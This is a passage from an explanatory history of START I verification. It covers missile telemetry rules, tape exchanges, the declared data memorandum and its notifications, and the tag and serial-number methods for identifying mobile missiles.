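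The rules made an exception for encapsulation because plasma, a gas of charged particles, surrounds a re-entry vehicle as it enters the atmosphere and blocks its radio signal. Engineers who want measurements from this phase have to record them on board.

The Minuteman II, an American ICBM, had a wider exception because its re-entry vehicle recorded data throughout the flight. American officials argued that redesigning such an old system would be difficult and expensive.

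A state that wanted to encrypt tests of an existing missile had to name the type at least 30 days before the first such test, and could not change its choice until it retired that type. When the treaty was signed, the United States had six existing types, including the Minuteman III and the Trident II, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The rule stopped a state from switching its two annual encrypted tests to whichever missile it most wanted to hide.

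Space launches needed separate treatment because some used missile parts. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Data Denial Agreement*, a memo from February 1990, explained that the office planned to use rocket motors like the Minuteman III's third stage to lift satellites into higher orbits. The office did not want to expose the satellites' own telemetry, so it recommended exempting payloads once they had separated from the final boost stage. It acknowledged that an exemption from the moment of launch would carry a greater risk of secret Soviet development. The treaty exempted objects from the rules on encryption and encapsulation once they had reached orbit or escape velocity.

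The American paper of December 1990 would also have let a state remove parts of the exchanged data if they revealed a fault that created significant national security concerns. The official commentary on the signed treaty lists no such right, so a state had to hand over the recording even if it revealed such a fault.

### Checking the tapes against the broadcast

START I required the parties to broadcast telemetry openly and to exchange tapes of it, so analysts could compare each tape with whatever their own antennas had picked up. Recordings made by interception had been noisy and often lacked the early part of the flight, and a tape with nothing to check it against would have meant relying on the state whose compliance was in question.

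If American stations had recorded a Soviet missile from the second minute of flight until the last re-entry vehicle separated, analysts could compare their recording with the Soviet tape. If the two matched, they had good reason to trust the tape and could use it to repair the noisy parts of their own recording. They also had some reason to trust the tape's first two minutes, when the missile was below the stations' horizon, because a forger who altered only that part would have had to make its acceleration, staging times and frame structure fit the section the Americans already held.

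The acceleration profile provided another check, because it had to agree with the accelerometer channel on the tape and with the path that American radars had observed. These checks made a useful forgery hard to produce within 50 days, though they did not prove that the hidden part was genuine.

Encapsulated data posed a harder problem, because nobody outside could intercept them during the plasma phase. The protocol dealt with this by placing open broadcasts on either side of the gap:

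1. Before the plasma formed, the re-entry vehicle broadcast all its measurements.
2. During the plasma phase, it recorded them on board.
3. If it was still in flight when the plasma cleared, it resumed broadcasting and also sent some of the measurements it had just recorded.
4. If the testing state recovered the recording, it had to deliver a tape of it to the other side.

The other side could then compare the tape with the broadcasts it had intercepted. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the broadcasts were meant to help the monitoring state verify that the tapes were authentic. Analysts only had to check whether the same strings of bits appeared in both. They did not need to understand the measurements, and the testing state did not have to provide a key to them.

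The duty had several gaps. It applied only "when possible", and a state did not have to install a transmitter in a re-entry vehicle just for this purpose. Some vehicles hit the ground or sea while still surrounded by plasma, so they could not transmit afterwards. If the recorder was lost, there was no tape. These gaps mattered less for START I than they might seem to, because the evidence on throw-weight and the number of re-entry vehicles came from earlier in the flight, where no exception applied. By the time a re-entry vehicle reached the plasma phase, the boosters had finished firing and the missile had released its payload.

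The tapes also offered the protection Faga had wanted. If Soviet transmitters became weaker, or the United States lost another listening post, American analysts would still receive the data. But they would be less able to authenticate the tapes, because they would have less recorded data of their own to compare with them.

### Complaints and confidentiality

A tape could arrive blank or unreadable without any bad faith, because copying and shipping can damage it. The receiving state had 45 days to report that a tape was incomplete or too poor in quality to process. The testing state then had 30 days to send new copies, if possible, or explain what had gone wrong. Counting the original 50-day deadline, the receiving state could wait 125 days after a flight for new copies or an explanation.

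An explanation was enough to meet the obligation, even if it did not fill the gap in the data. A state that was still dissatisfied could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. It was in a stronger position than under SALT II, because a complaint about missing minutes on a tape revealed nothing about its satellites or listening posts. The other side had made the tape and knew what should be on it.

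The State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, another, later annex, allowed only the state that had supplied telemetry data to release them to the public, unless the parties agreed otherwise. Officials could share the data with colleagues who needed them to carry out the treaty. The rule protected details of missile design and probably made both governments more willing to exchange telemetry. It also prevented outside scientists and journalists from testing a government's claim that the other side's telemetry did or did not show a violation.

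### What a test flight could not show

Telemetry from a flight test describes only the missile that was flown. It can show that a missile type has flown with six re-entry vehicles, but not how many are on another missile of that type in a silo or submarine. It also does not help with counting missiles or finding hidden ones.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits START I's telemetry rules with ensuring that Moscow did not try to add warheads to its existing missile types. That is plausible where adding warheads would have required a flight test. START I prohibited flight tests with more re-entry vehicles than the number attributed to the type, and engineers would normally want to test a new arrangement before relying on it. The separation data and acceleration profile from such a test would have revealed the extra releases.

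But the argument is weaker for a missile whose owner had already tested a larger load. The Soviet SS-N-23, for example, had apparently flown before the treaty with more re-entry vehicles than the negotiators meant to count. The Soviet Union could in principle have gone back to the larger load without another flight, so no new telemetry would have revealed the change. To detect such a change, the United States depended on its inspections of deployed missiles.

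## The declared database and the notifications that kept it current

A test flight showed what one type of missile could do, but START I's limits applied to whole forces. Each side began its count of the other's forces with the numbers, locations and technical data that the other side had declared in the treaty's Memorandum of Understanding (MOU). Forces change from week to week, so the treaty also required formal messages, called notifications, to keep the data current.

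### What the Memorandum contained

The MOU described both forces as they stood on 1 September 1990, eleven months before the signing. According to the US government's commentary, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the negotiators chose that date late in 1990 to leave time to exchange data and study the other side's figures before signature. Each side could then ask about apparent omissions, such as a missing base, before the presidents signed.

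| Part of the MOU | Contents |
|---|---|
| Section I | Warheads and throw-weight attributed to each type of missile, and warheads attributed to bombers |
| Section II | Totals for the treaty's main limits |
| Section III | Missiles that counted as fewer warheads than before, by base |
| Section IV | Totals for lesser limits, such as those on spare mobile missiles and test launchers |
| Annexes A to C | ICBMs, SLBMs and bombers, base by base |
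| Annexes D and E | Space launch sites, and facilities that had closed (none at signature) |
| Annexes F to H | Dimensions and other technical data for missiles, bombers and cruise missiles |
| Annex I | Other lists, including missiles on display, rocket-motor plants and inspectors' points of entry |
| Annex J | Rules for coordinates, diagrams, photographs and measurements |

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1997) breaks the September 1990 warhead totals down by weapon. The Soviet figures for SLBMs and bombers below come from subtracting the paper's ICBM entries from the overall totals given earlier.

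| Attributed warheads on | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 2,450 | 6,612 |
| SLBMs | 5,760 | 2,804 |
| Heavy bombers | 2,353 | 855 |
| Total | 10,563 | 10,271 |

The two totals were close, but the Soviet Union had almost two-thirds of its attributed warheads on ICBMs, while the United States had more than half on submarines.

The individual entries are easy to check against each other. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists 50 U.S. MX missiles with 500 warheads and 500 Minuteman IIIs with 1,500, or ten and three warheads per missile. It lists 288 warheads for the Soviet road-mobile SS-25, which must also mean 288 missiles, since each missile counted as one warhead.

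A state wrote "NONE" if it had no items in a category and a dash if the category did not apply to it. It left a blank if the data did not yet exist but it had promised to supply them later. "NONE" was therefore a declaration, and a single photograph could disprove it. The MOU also listed sites that inspectors had no right to visit, so it covered much of the industry and support network behind the weapons.

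### Coordinates, diagrams and photographs

Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU*, each side gave locations to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, close enough to find a missile base on a satellite photograph. If two similar-looking sites lay within a minute of each other, the owner generally had to add seconds, which are about 31 metres each. A state that still could not tell two places apart could ask the owner, which had 15 days to reply.

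For sites open to most kinds of inspection, each side also supplied a scale diagram showing the boundary, the road and rail entrances and a north arrow. The diagram had to include every building intended for the declared weapons and large enough to hold them, unless its doors were too small to let one through. When inspectors arrived, their hosts gave them an updated copy.

These diagrams led to some detailed questions. The US State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) record one about Bershet', a base for rail-mobile missiles, where the diagram left out some railway spurs. The United States dropped the matter once the two sides reached an understanding about the spurs.

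The parties' amended rules required agreement in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission before a state could redraw a site's boundary to exclude a building. Otherwise, a state could have used a boundary change to put a building out of inspectors' reach. The US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements ("S" Series)* (2002) include a new boundary that the parties agreed in May 1996 for the mobile-missile base at Teykovo.

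The black-and-white photographs showed each missile side-on, next to a gauge painted in alternating half-metre sections so that an analyst could take measurements from the print. The technical annexes gave dimensions under two metres to the nearest centimetre and longer ones to the nearest ten centimetres. Before the treaty entered into force, each side also exhibited its weapons to the other side's officers, who could measure them and compare the results with the declared figures.

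The diagrams were due 30 days after signature. A treaty does not normally bind anyone until it enters into force, so the parties agreed to apply these rules provisionally, at first for twelve months.

### Listed figures and agreed figures

Signing the treaty did not mean that either government accepted the other's figures as true. According to the official commentary, a number in the MOU was "agreed" only if it was described that way in the text. A state that later found a mistake could therefore challenge the figure without being told it had already accepted it.

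The main exception was Section I, which held the agreed warhead numbers described earlier and the agreed throw-weights of existing missile types. Article III of the treaty, reproduced in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I Treaty*, specified that the warhead numbers in the MOU were the ones counted towards the limits.

The two kinds of figure needed different treatment because they could be wrong in different ways. A photograph or a visit could show that a base had 11 launchers and not 12, but the warhead number attributed to a missile was partly negotiated. The Soviet SS-N-18, an SLBM, had counted as seven warheads, and the parties settled on three. No photograph could prove that three was correct, so the warhead totals would have had no fixed basis if the figure had stayed open to challenge. The parties also fixed throw-weights to the nearest 50 kilograms and ruled out any change to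 the attributed warhead number or throw-weight of the SS-18, the Soviet heavy ICBM.

The listed data contained mistakes. According to the American commentary, Annex I swapped the US names for two versions of the Soviet Bison bomber. A later set of corrections, also reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, raised the number of spare Soviet missiles for mobile launchers from 60 to 66. The extra six were the silo version of the SS-24, which the Soviet Union also based on trains. The corrected total included them even though they were not for mobile launchers, and a footnote said so. Both totals were well below the cap of 250.

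Some entries were already out of date when the treaty was signed. The Soviet totals included 12 SS-N-17 missiles on a single submarine, whose launchers the Soviet Union had eliminated before July 1991. The MOU still listed the missiles because its data described forces as of 1 September 1990, and they were due to be removed at the first update.

### The 37 test launchers

The Soviet Union declared 37 fixed test launchers, the silos and pads used for trial missile flights. The treaty would limit each side to 25 from its first day.

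By making that declaration, the Soviet Union in effect told the Americans how many launchers it would have to destroy. It had to destroy twelve before the treaty entered into force, then give up another five because the limit fell to 20 after seven years.

If Moscow had declared only 25 launchers, the other 12 large structures at its test ranges would have been visible to American satellites with no database entry to account for them. Declaring all 37 gave American analysts a starting number, and they could track reductions from it. Moscow had listed that figure, but the two sides had not agreed on it, so if the Americans had counted 39, they could still have argued that 14 launchers had to go to get down to 25.

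### Deadlines for reporting changes

The treaty required a complete new set of data within 30 days of its entry into force, so the first full update was due by 4 January 1995, more than four years after the date of the original figures. Each side then sent a full update within 30 days of the end of each six-month period, the first of which began on 1 January 1995. That is why the data sets that outside groups published tend to date from January or July.

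Between these updates, each side had to report individual events. The US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty* gives a deadline for reporting almost every kind of event.

| Event | Deadline for the notification |
|---|---|
| Any change in the declared data that no other rule covered | Within 5 days |
| Start of digging for a new silo | Within 5 days |
| Arrival of a non-deployed missile after a transit | Within 48 hours |
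| Relocation of a deployed mobile launcher | 24 hours before departure and within 48 hours of arrival |
| Heavy bomber's stay of more than 24 hours at another listed site | Within 8 hours of passing the 24-hour mark |
| New facility, or a change in a facility's function | 30 days before |
| New plant for making missiles | 90 days before the first missile or first stage leaves |
| Conversion or elimination of a weapon | 30 days before work starts |
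| Planned forces at the end of the year | By 1 February |

In *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification*, a report for the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Thomson (1992) counted 82 types of notification in this protocol and another 22 for inspections.

A five-day notice gave the type, number and location of the items, the date of the change, and the serial number of any mobile ICBM involved. If a state lost a weapon in an accident, it had to give the approximate place and, if it knew them, the circumstances. One event could alter several entries. Taking a silo out of service, for example, changed the figures for its base and the national totals for launchers, warheads and throw-weight. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (1991) includes an agreed statement that one message would be enough for each event.

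In the 1 February notice, each side listed how many missiles, launchers and bombers of each type it planned to have deployed on 31 December, and how many it planned to convert or eliminate. If it later expected to finish the year with more of any type deployed than it had forecast, it had to give the other side 30 days' warning.

Notices of flight tests supported the telemetry rules described earlier by letting operators at listening stations know where to tune their receivers. The testing state had to give its broadcast frequencies to the nearest megahertz, the type of modulation, and whether it would use encryption or encapsulation on that flight.

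The deadlines left some gaps. A non-deployed missile could be in transit for up to 30 days, and its owner had 48 hours after arrival to report the move, so the notice could come as late as 32 days after the missile left. Deployed mobile launchers had a stricter rule that required notice before departure, presumably because a launcher carrying a missile is ready for use, unlike a missile in a crate.

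### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

A 1987 agreement had already set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the United States and the Soviet Union. Under START I, these centres sent and received the notifications and confirmed receipt, as Thomson explains. After the Soviet Union broke up, the parties also provided for equivalent centres in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

The messages followed numbered formats. By 2002 the list had grown to 153 formats, according to the US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), including routine ones such as flight plans for inspectors' aircraft. Each notification also had its own number. If a launcher was going to leave a day late, the owner sent a second message that cited the first one's number and gave the new date. The parties used separate formats to ask what a notification meant and to correct one.

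Diagrams and photographs went through diplomatic channels instead. A state that announced a new facility that required a diagram had 48 hours after the notification to send one.

Confirmed receipt and cross-references mattered because the main claim in a notification was often a date or time. If a photograph contradicted a notification, both governments had the same numbered message on file and could not easily dispute its contents or when it had arrived.

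### How a notification turned a sighting into a test

The notifications gave analysts a prediction to compare with satellite photographs. Analysts needed this prediction to tell whether a mobile launcher in a photograph was one that its owner had declared.

Suppose the Soviet Union has declared nine mobile launchers at base A and six at base B. On Monday the Americans receive notice that one launcher will leave A for B on Tuesday, so they can point a satellite at the road and both bases. By Friday a second message has confirmed the arrival, so A should have eight launchers and B seven. If both bases then have to open their shelters and the photographs show nine and seven, either there is one more launcher than declared or one of the messages was false.

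Without the notifications, the same photographs would be much weaker evidence. The owner could claim that a launcher had moved from one base to the other between the two pictures, or had just come back from repair. Under START I the owner had to report such movements, some of them in advance, so it could not invent one later to explain away a photograph.

A state had to report changes in its declared data, most of them within five days. If no notification arrived, the last figures should still have been correct, apart from recent changes and missiles being moved, and the other side could check them against new satellite photographs. If a satellite photographed digging at a silo base and no notification came within five days of the start of work, the Americans had grounds to ask about it long before there was a silo to count.

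Notices that came after the event could also be useful. When a road-mobile launcher travelled outside its deployment area, the owner's arrival notice had to give its position, with the date and time, for at least one moment in every four days of the journey. By then it was too late to aim a satellite, but analysts could check the reported positions against photographs they already had. An owner who reported a false position risked being caught, because it could not be sure what the other side had seen that day.

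Thomson describes a similar use for notices of elimination. After receiving one, the other side had 30 days to decide whether to watch by satellite, ask for a display in the open or send inspectors, where the treaty allowed it. The owner had to name the place, date and procedure, so observers knew what they should see.

The method was weakest for launchers on routine trips. The protocol required 24 hours' notice before a rail-mobile launcher left its garrison for a routine movement, but no such notice for a road-mobile launcher that stayed inside its deployment area. According to Thomson, at most 15 per cent of road-mobile missiles were allowed outside their restricted areas at one time. A photograph of a launcher in a forest within the deployment area was therefore consistent with the declaration, and analysts had to wait for the launchers to return, or ask for a display at the base, before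 they could count them. Undeclared missiles generated no notifications. Without the declarations, American intelligence could establish more about some weapons than others.

### Suspending the notifications in a crisis

Each side could suspend notifications, inspections and open displays after announcing an "operational dispersal", in which it spread out its forces because it feared for their survival. It had to make the announcement within 18 hours of the start of the dispersal and give its reasons. It also had to list what it was suspending.

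The treaty did not limit the number or length of these dispersals, though the parties declared that they would be rare. After a dispersal ended, the state had three days to send either all the notifications it had missed or a complete new set of data, together with any reports of movements still under way. If it chose the new data, it still had to send the missed notifications about flight tests, throw-weight and new types of weapon.

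This was a large exemption, but neither government would probably have signed without it, because no state would report the movements of its mobile missiles to a country it expected to attack. It also made the database least reliable during a crisis, when the two governments most feared each other. The duty to update it afterwards limited this problem, because the other side could compare the new figures with the last ones from before the crisis.

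### Submarines in the shipyard

The treaty's definition of a "facility", in the US State Department's *Definitions Annex*, covers many kinds of site, from submarine bases to places where old missiles are displayed, but not shipyards. When a missile submarine was in a shipyard for an overhaul or a conversion, its owner still listed it at its home base.

According to the official commentary, shipyards were not inspected because they are full of sensitive equipment that the owner could not adequately protect while inspectors were present, and because satellites can generally track submarines without help. Both sides' navies had secrets in those yards that were unrelated to the number of missiles.

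The omission had little effect on accuracy, because START I counted a submarine's launch tubes, even when empty, from the day the submarine first entered the water. A state therefore could not lower its total by sending submarines for repair. Nor could it store missiles at the shipyards, because they were not among the places where the treaty allowed spare SLBMs. The treaty also allowed no more than two missile submarines in dry dock within five kilometres of the boundary of each submarine base.

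The American base at Holy Loch in Scotland caused a different problem. The treaty required both sides to base their strategic weapons on their own territory, and the United States held that its submarines operated from Holy Loch without being based there. The MOU listed the submarines and the ships that serviced them under a missile facility in Charleston, South Carolina. On the day of the signing, Secretary of State Baker wrote to his Soviet counterpart that the United States would end operations at Holy Loch within five months of the treaty's entry into force. The Soviet foreign minister replied that his country would not set up anything similar.

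### What stayed secret

Much of the MOU became public, so groups such as the Arms Control Association could publish the totals by missile type and track them from one update to the next. Coordinates and site diagrams were more sensitive and fell under the same restriction on publication as telemetry data.

The parties settled the rules for notifications in May 1994, seven months before the treaty took effect. Neither side could ever publish the original text of the other's messages, or the names and passport numbers in them. Whether and when the other information could be released depended on the format of the notification. In the 2002 list, 100 of the 153 formats covered information that either side could release three months after the event, including the six-monthly updates and most reports of eliminations. For another 29, the state that sent the information could extend the ban indefinitely.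 Most of the notices about moving and dispersing mobile missiles came under this rule.

The remaining 24, which stayed confidential, included accidental losses, the serial numbers of mobile missiles, requests for open displays, complaints about telemetry tapes and messages about meetings of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. Outsiders could see that a declared total had fallen by ten missiles and check the arithmetic, but without the coordinates or the complaints they had to rely on the two governments to say whether the figures matched what was on the ground.

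## From tamper-resistant tags to serial numbers on mobile missiles, 1980 to 1991

Mobile missiles of the same type look alike, so an inspector at a declared base can count them but cannot tell by looking whether each one was declared or is an extra from elsewhere. From 1980 onwards, American analysts studied marks that would set the permitted missiles apart, and US government laboratories later spent about $30 million on marks that a hostile state could not copy or move. START I used none of these marks. Each side put serial numbers on its own mobile missiles and told the other side the numbers.

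### A limit that was hard to count

In June 1989 the United States still sought to ban mobile ICBMs in the START talks. Scowcroft (1989), in *Meeting with the National Security Council*, told President Bush that this was largely because the United States could not count the Soviet ones accurately. The Soviets might hide missiles and launchers and bring them out in a crisis. The proposed ban had become awkward because Bush had recently decided to fund two American mobile missiles.

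A background paper for the same meeting described a dilemma: measures that make mobile missiles easier to detect also make them easier to attack.

The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 310* (1988) had already allowed for a compromise. The United States would consider permitting a strictly limited number of mobile missiles if the two sides could agree on effective verification. At their Moscow summit that year, Reagan and Gorbachev settled some of the elements that later went into START I, including the restricted areas and the monitoring at factory gates.

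### Turning a limit into a ban

In arms control, a tag is a mark or natural surface pattern that identifies one object and is hard to copy, transfer or tamper with. Thomas Garwin wrote a report on tags for the Office of Technology Assessment in 1980, and Steve Fetter examined their use on mobile missiles in a 1987 report for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In 1989, Fetter and Garwin argued in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* that tags turn a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items.

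Suppose a treaty permits 500 missiles. The other side makes exactly 500 tags, and each permitted missile gets one. Any missile without a genuine tag is then illegal, so seeing even one such missile proves a violation, whatever the total.

Inspections without tags rarely give a clear result. In an example from Fetter and Garwin, inspectors find 30 missiles at site A in January, 40 at site B in June and 50 at site C in December. The owner might have 120 missiles, or it might have only 50 and move them between sites. Inspecting every site at once would give the total, but it would also reveal where all the missiles were, which an attacker would want to know. With tags, inspectors can check the missiles at one site without learning where the others are.

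Fetter and Garwin worked out how often inspectors would have to look. A state hides 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area, and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding any missile that is there. If the missiles are scattered at random:

chance of finding one particular missile = 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002

chance that one inspection misses all 100 = 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

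chance that eight inspections miss all 100 = 0.82⁸ ≈ 0.20

Four inspections a year would therefore have about an 80 per cent chance of exposing the violation within two years. This chance is the same whether the treaty allows 200 missiles or 2,000.

The result depends heavily on how the state cheats. With ten illegal missiles instead of 100, the same eight inspections have only a 15 per cent chance of finding one. If the state parks all 100 in a single patch that covers 1 per cent of the area, inspectors who choose that patch will almost certainly find some of them, but they have only about an 8 per cent chance of choosing it in eight attempts. A state that knew how the inspections worked would presumably keep its extra missiles together.

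### What a tag has to withstand

If the owner can copy a tag, it can put copies on any number of extra missiles. It can also move genuine tags to whichever missiles the inspectors are about to see, if doing so leaves no trace. When inspectors read a tag by radio, the owner might relay the signal from a genuine tag somewhere else. Fetter and Garwin suggested offering a prize to anyone who could defeat a proposed design before a treaty relied on it.

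The owner also worries that the other side might build a homing beacon or a listening device into the tags. Fetter and Garwin proposed that the issuing side supply twice as many as needed, so that the owner could pick half at random and take them apart.

The tag's location also matters. A tag on a tank's mudguard is nearly useless, because the owner can unbolt the mudguard and fit it to another tank. The turret is better, since it accounts for much of the tank's value and is hard to swap or hide. Mobile missiles are harder to tag. Fetter and Garwin thought that aerodynamics probably ruled out a permanent tag on the missile itself, which left the canister. But an owner could send a tagged canister to a depot empty, or with a dummy inside, and bring it back with an undeclared missile.

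One remedy was to let the owner open canisters only at designated depots, with inspectors at the gates. Another was to wrap each canister in a mesh of one continuous optical fibre. Light would run through the fibre constantly, and the tag would record the interruption if anyone cut the fibre to remove the missile.

Some tag designs would have let one side check the other's missiles without a visit. A tag might send out its position once every ten days. If the owner moved its missiles daily, the other side would know where only a tenth of them were at any time. Or a tag might only record its movements. If a satellite photographed a missile on a road on 3 May, the owner could later produce the tag that had recorded being there that day. This would have required reliable electronics, because a tag that recorded the wrong position would make a legal missile look illegal.

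None of this would find a missile that never left a secret store. But tags would stop the owner from mixing secret missiles with legal ones, so it would need a separate, hidden system to build, test, repair and store the secret ones. That system would be expensive, and an accident could expose it.

Fetter and Garwin also doubted that an inspector would ever find an untagged missile, because a cheating state would rather delay or refuse the inspection. The other side would then have to act on the refusal, and tags might make this harder, because the world might come to accept only a missing tag as proof. This seriously weakens the idea that one sighting proves a violation, although a refusal would still be some evidence.

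### The laboratory programme

In the mid-1980s the Department of Energy asked Sandia National Laboratories to develop a tag for first-stage rocket motors. Jim Fuller, who managed part of the programme for the department, recalls what followed in *US START TID Development Program* (2006), written some fifteen years after the events.

Sandia's design was the reflective particle tag, a patch of clear plastic full of tiny flakes of a shiny iron mineral. According to *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994), a contractor's report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, a technician applied the mixture directly to the object, where the flakes set in random positions and at random tilts. A reading device lit the patch from 20 angles and took a picture each time. At a later inspection, a computer calculated how well 20 new pictures matched the originals.

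The tag was hard to forge because each flake flashed at some lighting angles and stayed dark at others. A flat photograph of the patch would match at most one picture, so a forger would have to reproduce the position and tilt of a very large number of flakes.

American officials showed the tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989. Around the same time, Lawrence Livermore, working for the Joint Staff, embarrassed the programme by defeating an early version of the tag "on the sly", as Fuller puts it. Much of the work on defeating tags was secret, and he does not explain how Livermore did it.

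The failure probably helped to bring in more money. Seven laboratories took part in the enlarged programme, and when one developed a tag, another tried to defeat it. The laboratories assumed an opponent with an unlimited budget and plenty of time alone with the tag, and did not allow themselves any secret features. Fuller puts the total cost at $30 million over six years. Fetter and Garwin had thought about $10 million would pay for a demonstration programme, and had advised against spending too much on hardware before anyone knew what verification system it would serve.

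The other design that did well was the ultrasonic intrinsic tag, which added nothing to the missile. Many rocket motor casings are made of fibres set in resin, and the arrangement of the fibres varies from place to place. A scanner sent pulses of ultrasound into the casing and recorded the pattern of echoes. Because this pattern came from the casing itself, the owner could not move the tag to another missile without moving the casing.

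In tests, the ultrasonic scanner very rarely matched scans of different places, but it too often failed to match repeat scans of the same place. Hill and colleagues found that the readings were very sensitive to the scanner's exact position.

This kind of error is a serious problem for a treaty. If 2 per cent of genuine tags fail to match and inspectors read 50 tags at each inspection, they should expect one apparent violation per inspection on average, even if the owner is honest. Both sides would soon learn to ignore mismatches, and could mistake a real violation for another scanner fault.

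Hill and colleagues also assessed several designs that were further from use:

| Design | What identified the object | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STAR fibre-optic seal | Light leaking at random between glass fibres in a loop | Faulty connectors prevented a full test; not ready in June 1991 |
| Acoustic resonance | The frequencies at which the whole object vibrates | Promising, but readings did not repeat well enough |
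| Nonlinear junction tag | Radio signals sent back by a group of diodes | The signal changed too much with temperature |
| Cornerstone chip | An encrypted identity, with a sensor for tiny movements | Designed but not yet in production |
| Microvideography | The magnified surface of a printed label | Inspectors had to judge the match by eye |

A Pentagon-led working group had to approve any tag before the United States would consider proposing it for START. It accepted the improved reflective particle tag and the ultrasonic tag in 1991–92. Fuller remembers both as ready for deployment, but Hill and colleagues report that the ultrasonic tag's own laboratory recommended putting the system into storage after the tests, and that the Defense Nuclear Agency did not develop it further. Their report is probably more reliable because it came out soon after the work and describes the tests in detail.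 The reflective particle tag was much closer to use. The contractor had ten working systems, and an improved version that set under an ultraviolet lamp did better in a trial in April 1992.

By then the negotiators had finished the treaty without either tag.

### Why the treaty dropped the tags

In the last stage of the talks, the negotiators gave up on tags supplied by the inspecting side. They agreed instead on identifiers that Fuller calls "host supplied, host applied", meaning that the missile's owner would provide and apply the number.

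Fuller did not know why, and he writes that he was unaware of the government's overall strategy. He conjectures that one or both governments may have found the tags too complicated or too intrusive, or that political expediency in Washington may have decided the matter. Timing could also have played a part, since by his dates the two designs were approved close to the signing in July 1991 or after it.

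The technology also had problems that funding had not solved. In *Re* (Physics and Society), a letter published later in 2006, Fuller disputed that a wide choice of trustworthy tags already existed. The US government had only ever approved the two unpowered designs for use on strategic weapons. Most of the others were too easy to copy, or to remove and replace without leaving a trace. Powered tags offered the best protection against tampering, but their batteries needed servicing every two or three years, which gave the owner an excuse to handle the tag each time.

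### The rules in Annex 6

The US Department of State's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines a unique identifier as a non-repeating alphanumeric production number that the owner applies with its own technology. In practice, this was the serial number the factory already used.

Where the number went on a mobile ICBM depended on how the owner kept the missile and when it had left the factory:

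| Missile | Where the number went |
|---|---|
| In a canister, already in existence when the treaty was signed | Canister |
| In a canister, left the factory after signature | Canister and first stage |
| Not kept in a canister | First stage |

For canistered missiles built after signature, the owner had to declare both numbers so as to show which first stage was in which canister. The annex calls this a "one-to-one" relationship, and the owner could not change the numbers afterwards. Older missiles, including those the Soviet Union had already deployed, were exempt and so had the weaker form of identification. Soviet negotiators explained that the Soviet Union was not certain which first stage was in which canister. Opening every canister to find out would have been too burdensome.

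Inspectors could read the numbers on several kinds of visit, including the first inspections to check the declared data, later inspections to check updates, visits to new sites, inspections after a dispersal and inspections of eliminations. Officers stationed at factory gates could read them too. Missiles of a mobile type kept in silos were exempt, because nobody could read the number without lifting the missile out.

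The owner's escort chose where the inspectors stood, but they had to be able to read the number accurately from there. If part of the launcher hid the number, the owner had to repeat it somewhere visible. Inspectors could read the number on a first stage inside a canister only if it was visible without opening the canister, or if the owner took the missile out for elimination.

### Watching the factory gate

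A serial number is more useful if someone other than the owner has seen the missile enter service. Under START I, monitors did this at the gates of mobile-missile plants. They watched the perimeter and checked what came out, but did not go inside.

The escort had to tell the monitors at least 30 minutes before any vehicle or container large enough to hold a missile reached the gate, and say whether there was a missile inside. Each canister could hold only one missile. If the escort declared a missile, the monitors could read the number on the canister. If the escort declared a canister empty, the monitors could ask for proof, and the owner might remove an end cap to let them look inside. At the other road exits, monitors could measure vehicles and send any large enough to hold a missile to the main gate.

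At plants that made mobile missiles with several warheads, monitors could also check a vehicle or container up to five times a year for first-stage motors with their nozzles attached, presumably to stop the owner from shipping nearly complete stages and assembling the missiles elsewhere. The United States had also wanted to monitor the gates of rocket-motor plants, but did not get this in the Soviet Union.

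Both governments already had experience with the method. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had banned a class of shorter-range missiles, and under it American inspectors watched the gate of the Votkinsk plant in the Urals. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) describes how this monitoring broke down for a time in March 1990, when a new ICBM left the plant by rail during a dispute between the two sides. The inspectors could object, but they had no power to stop a missile from leaving.

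### One missile from factory to elimination

In a hypothetical example of how the parts fitted together, a Soviet-designed missile built in Russia in 1996 has the number K-4417 for its canister and S-2093 for its first stage.

1. **Factory gate.** The escort announces that a missile is coming out and gives the monitors its identifiers before it passes the gate. They read K-4417 on the canister. They cannot see the first stage, so they have only the owner's word for S-2093. The owner also sends both numbers to Washington in a notification.
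2. **Transit.** The missile travels by rail to a storage site and later to a base. The owner reports the moves, and the Americans update their records to show where K-4417 should be.
3. **Base.** Inspectors arrive to check an update of the declared data. They find ten missiles and read ten canisters. One is K-4417, as their records say it should be.
4. **Repair.** The missile leaves for a repair site. If inspectors visit the base while it is away, they should find nine missiles and no K-4417.
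5. **Elimination.** The missile goes to a designated site, because, as *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis* explains, the owner had to eliminate mobile ICBMs and their canisters at facilities for that purpose. Workers take the missile out of its canister. For the first time, inspectors can read the first stage, and they check that it says S-2093.

After that, neither number should appear again. If inspectors read K-4417 at another base a year later, the owner will have to explain why.

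### Which false statements a serial number exposes

Serial numbers provided part of what Fetter and Garwin had wanted. Any mobile missile whose number was missing from the American records was illegal, and a single reading could reveal this. But the owner made the numbers and could paint the same one on two missiles.

In a later chapter, *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin calculated how much this would matter for tanks. In their example, a treaty allows 20,000 tanks, spread over 50 sites. The owner adds 2,000 more with duplicate numbers, keeping the two tanks in each pair at different sites. Each week inspectors visit two sites and read the numbers on a tenth of the tanks there. They have about a 1.4 per cent chance of seeing both tanks of a pair in any week, and roughly a 50 per cent chance over a year.

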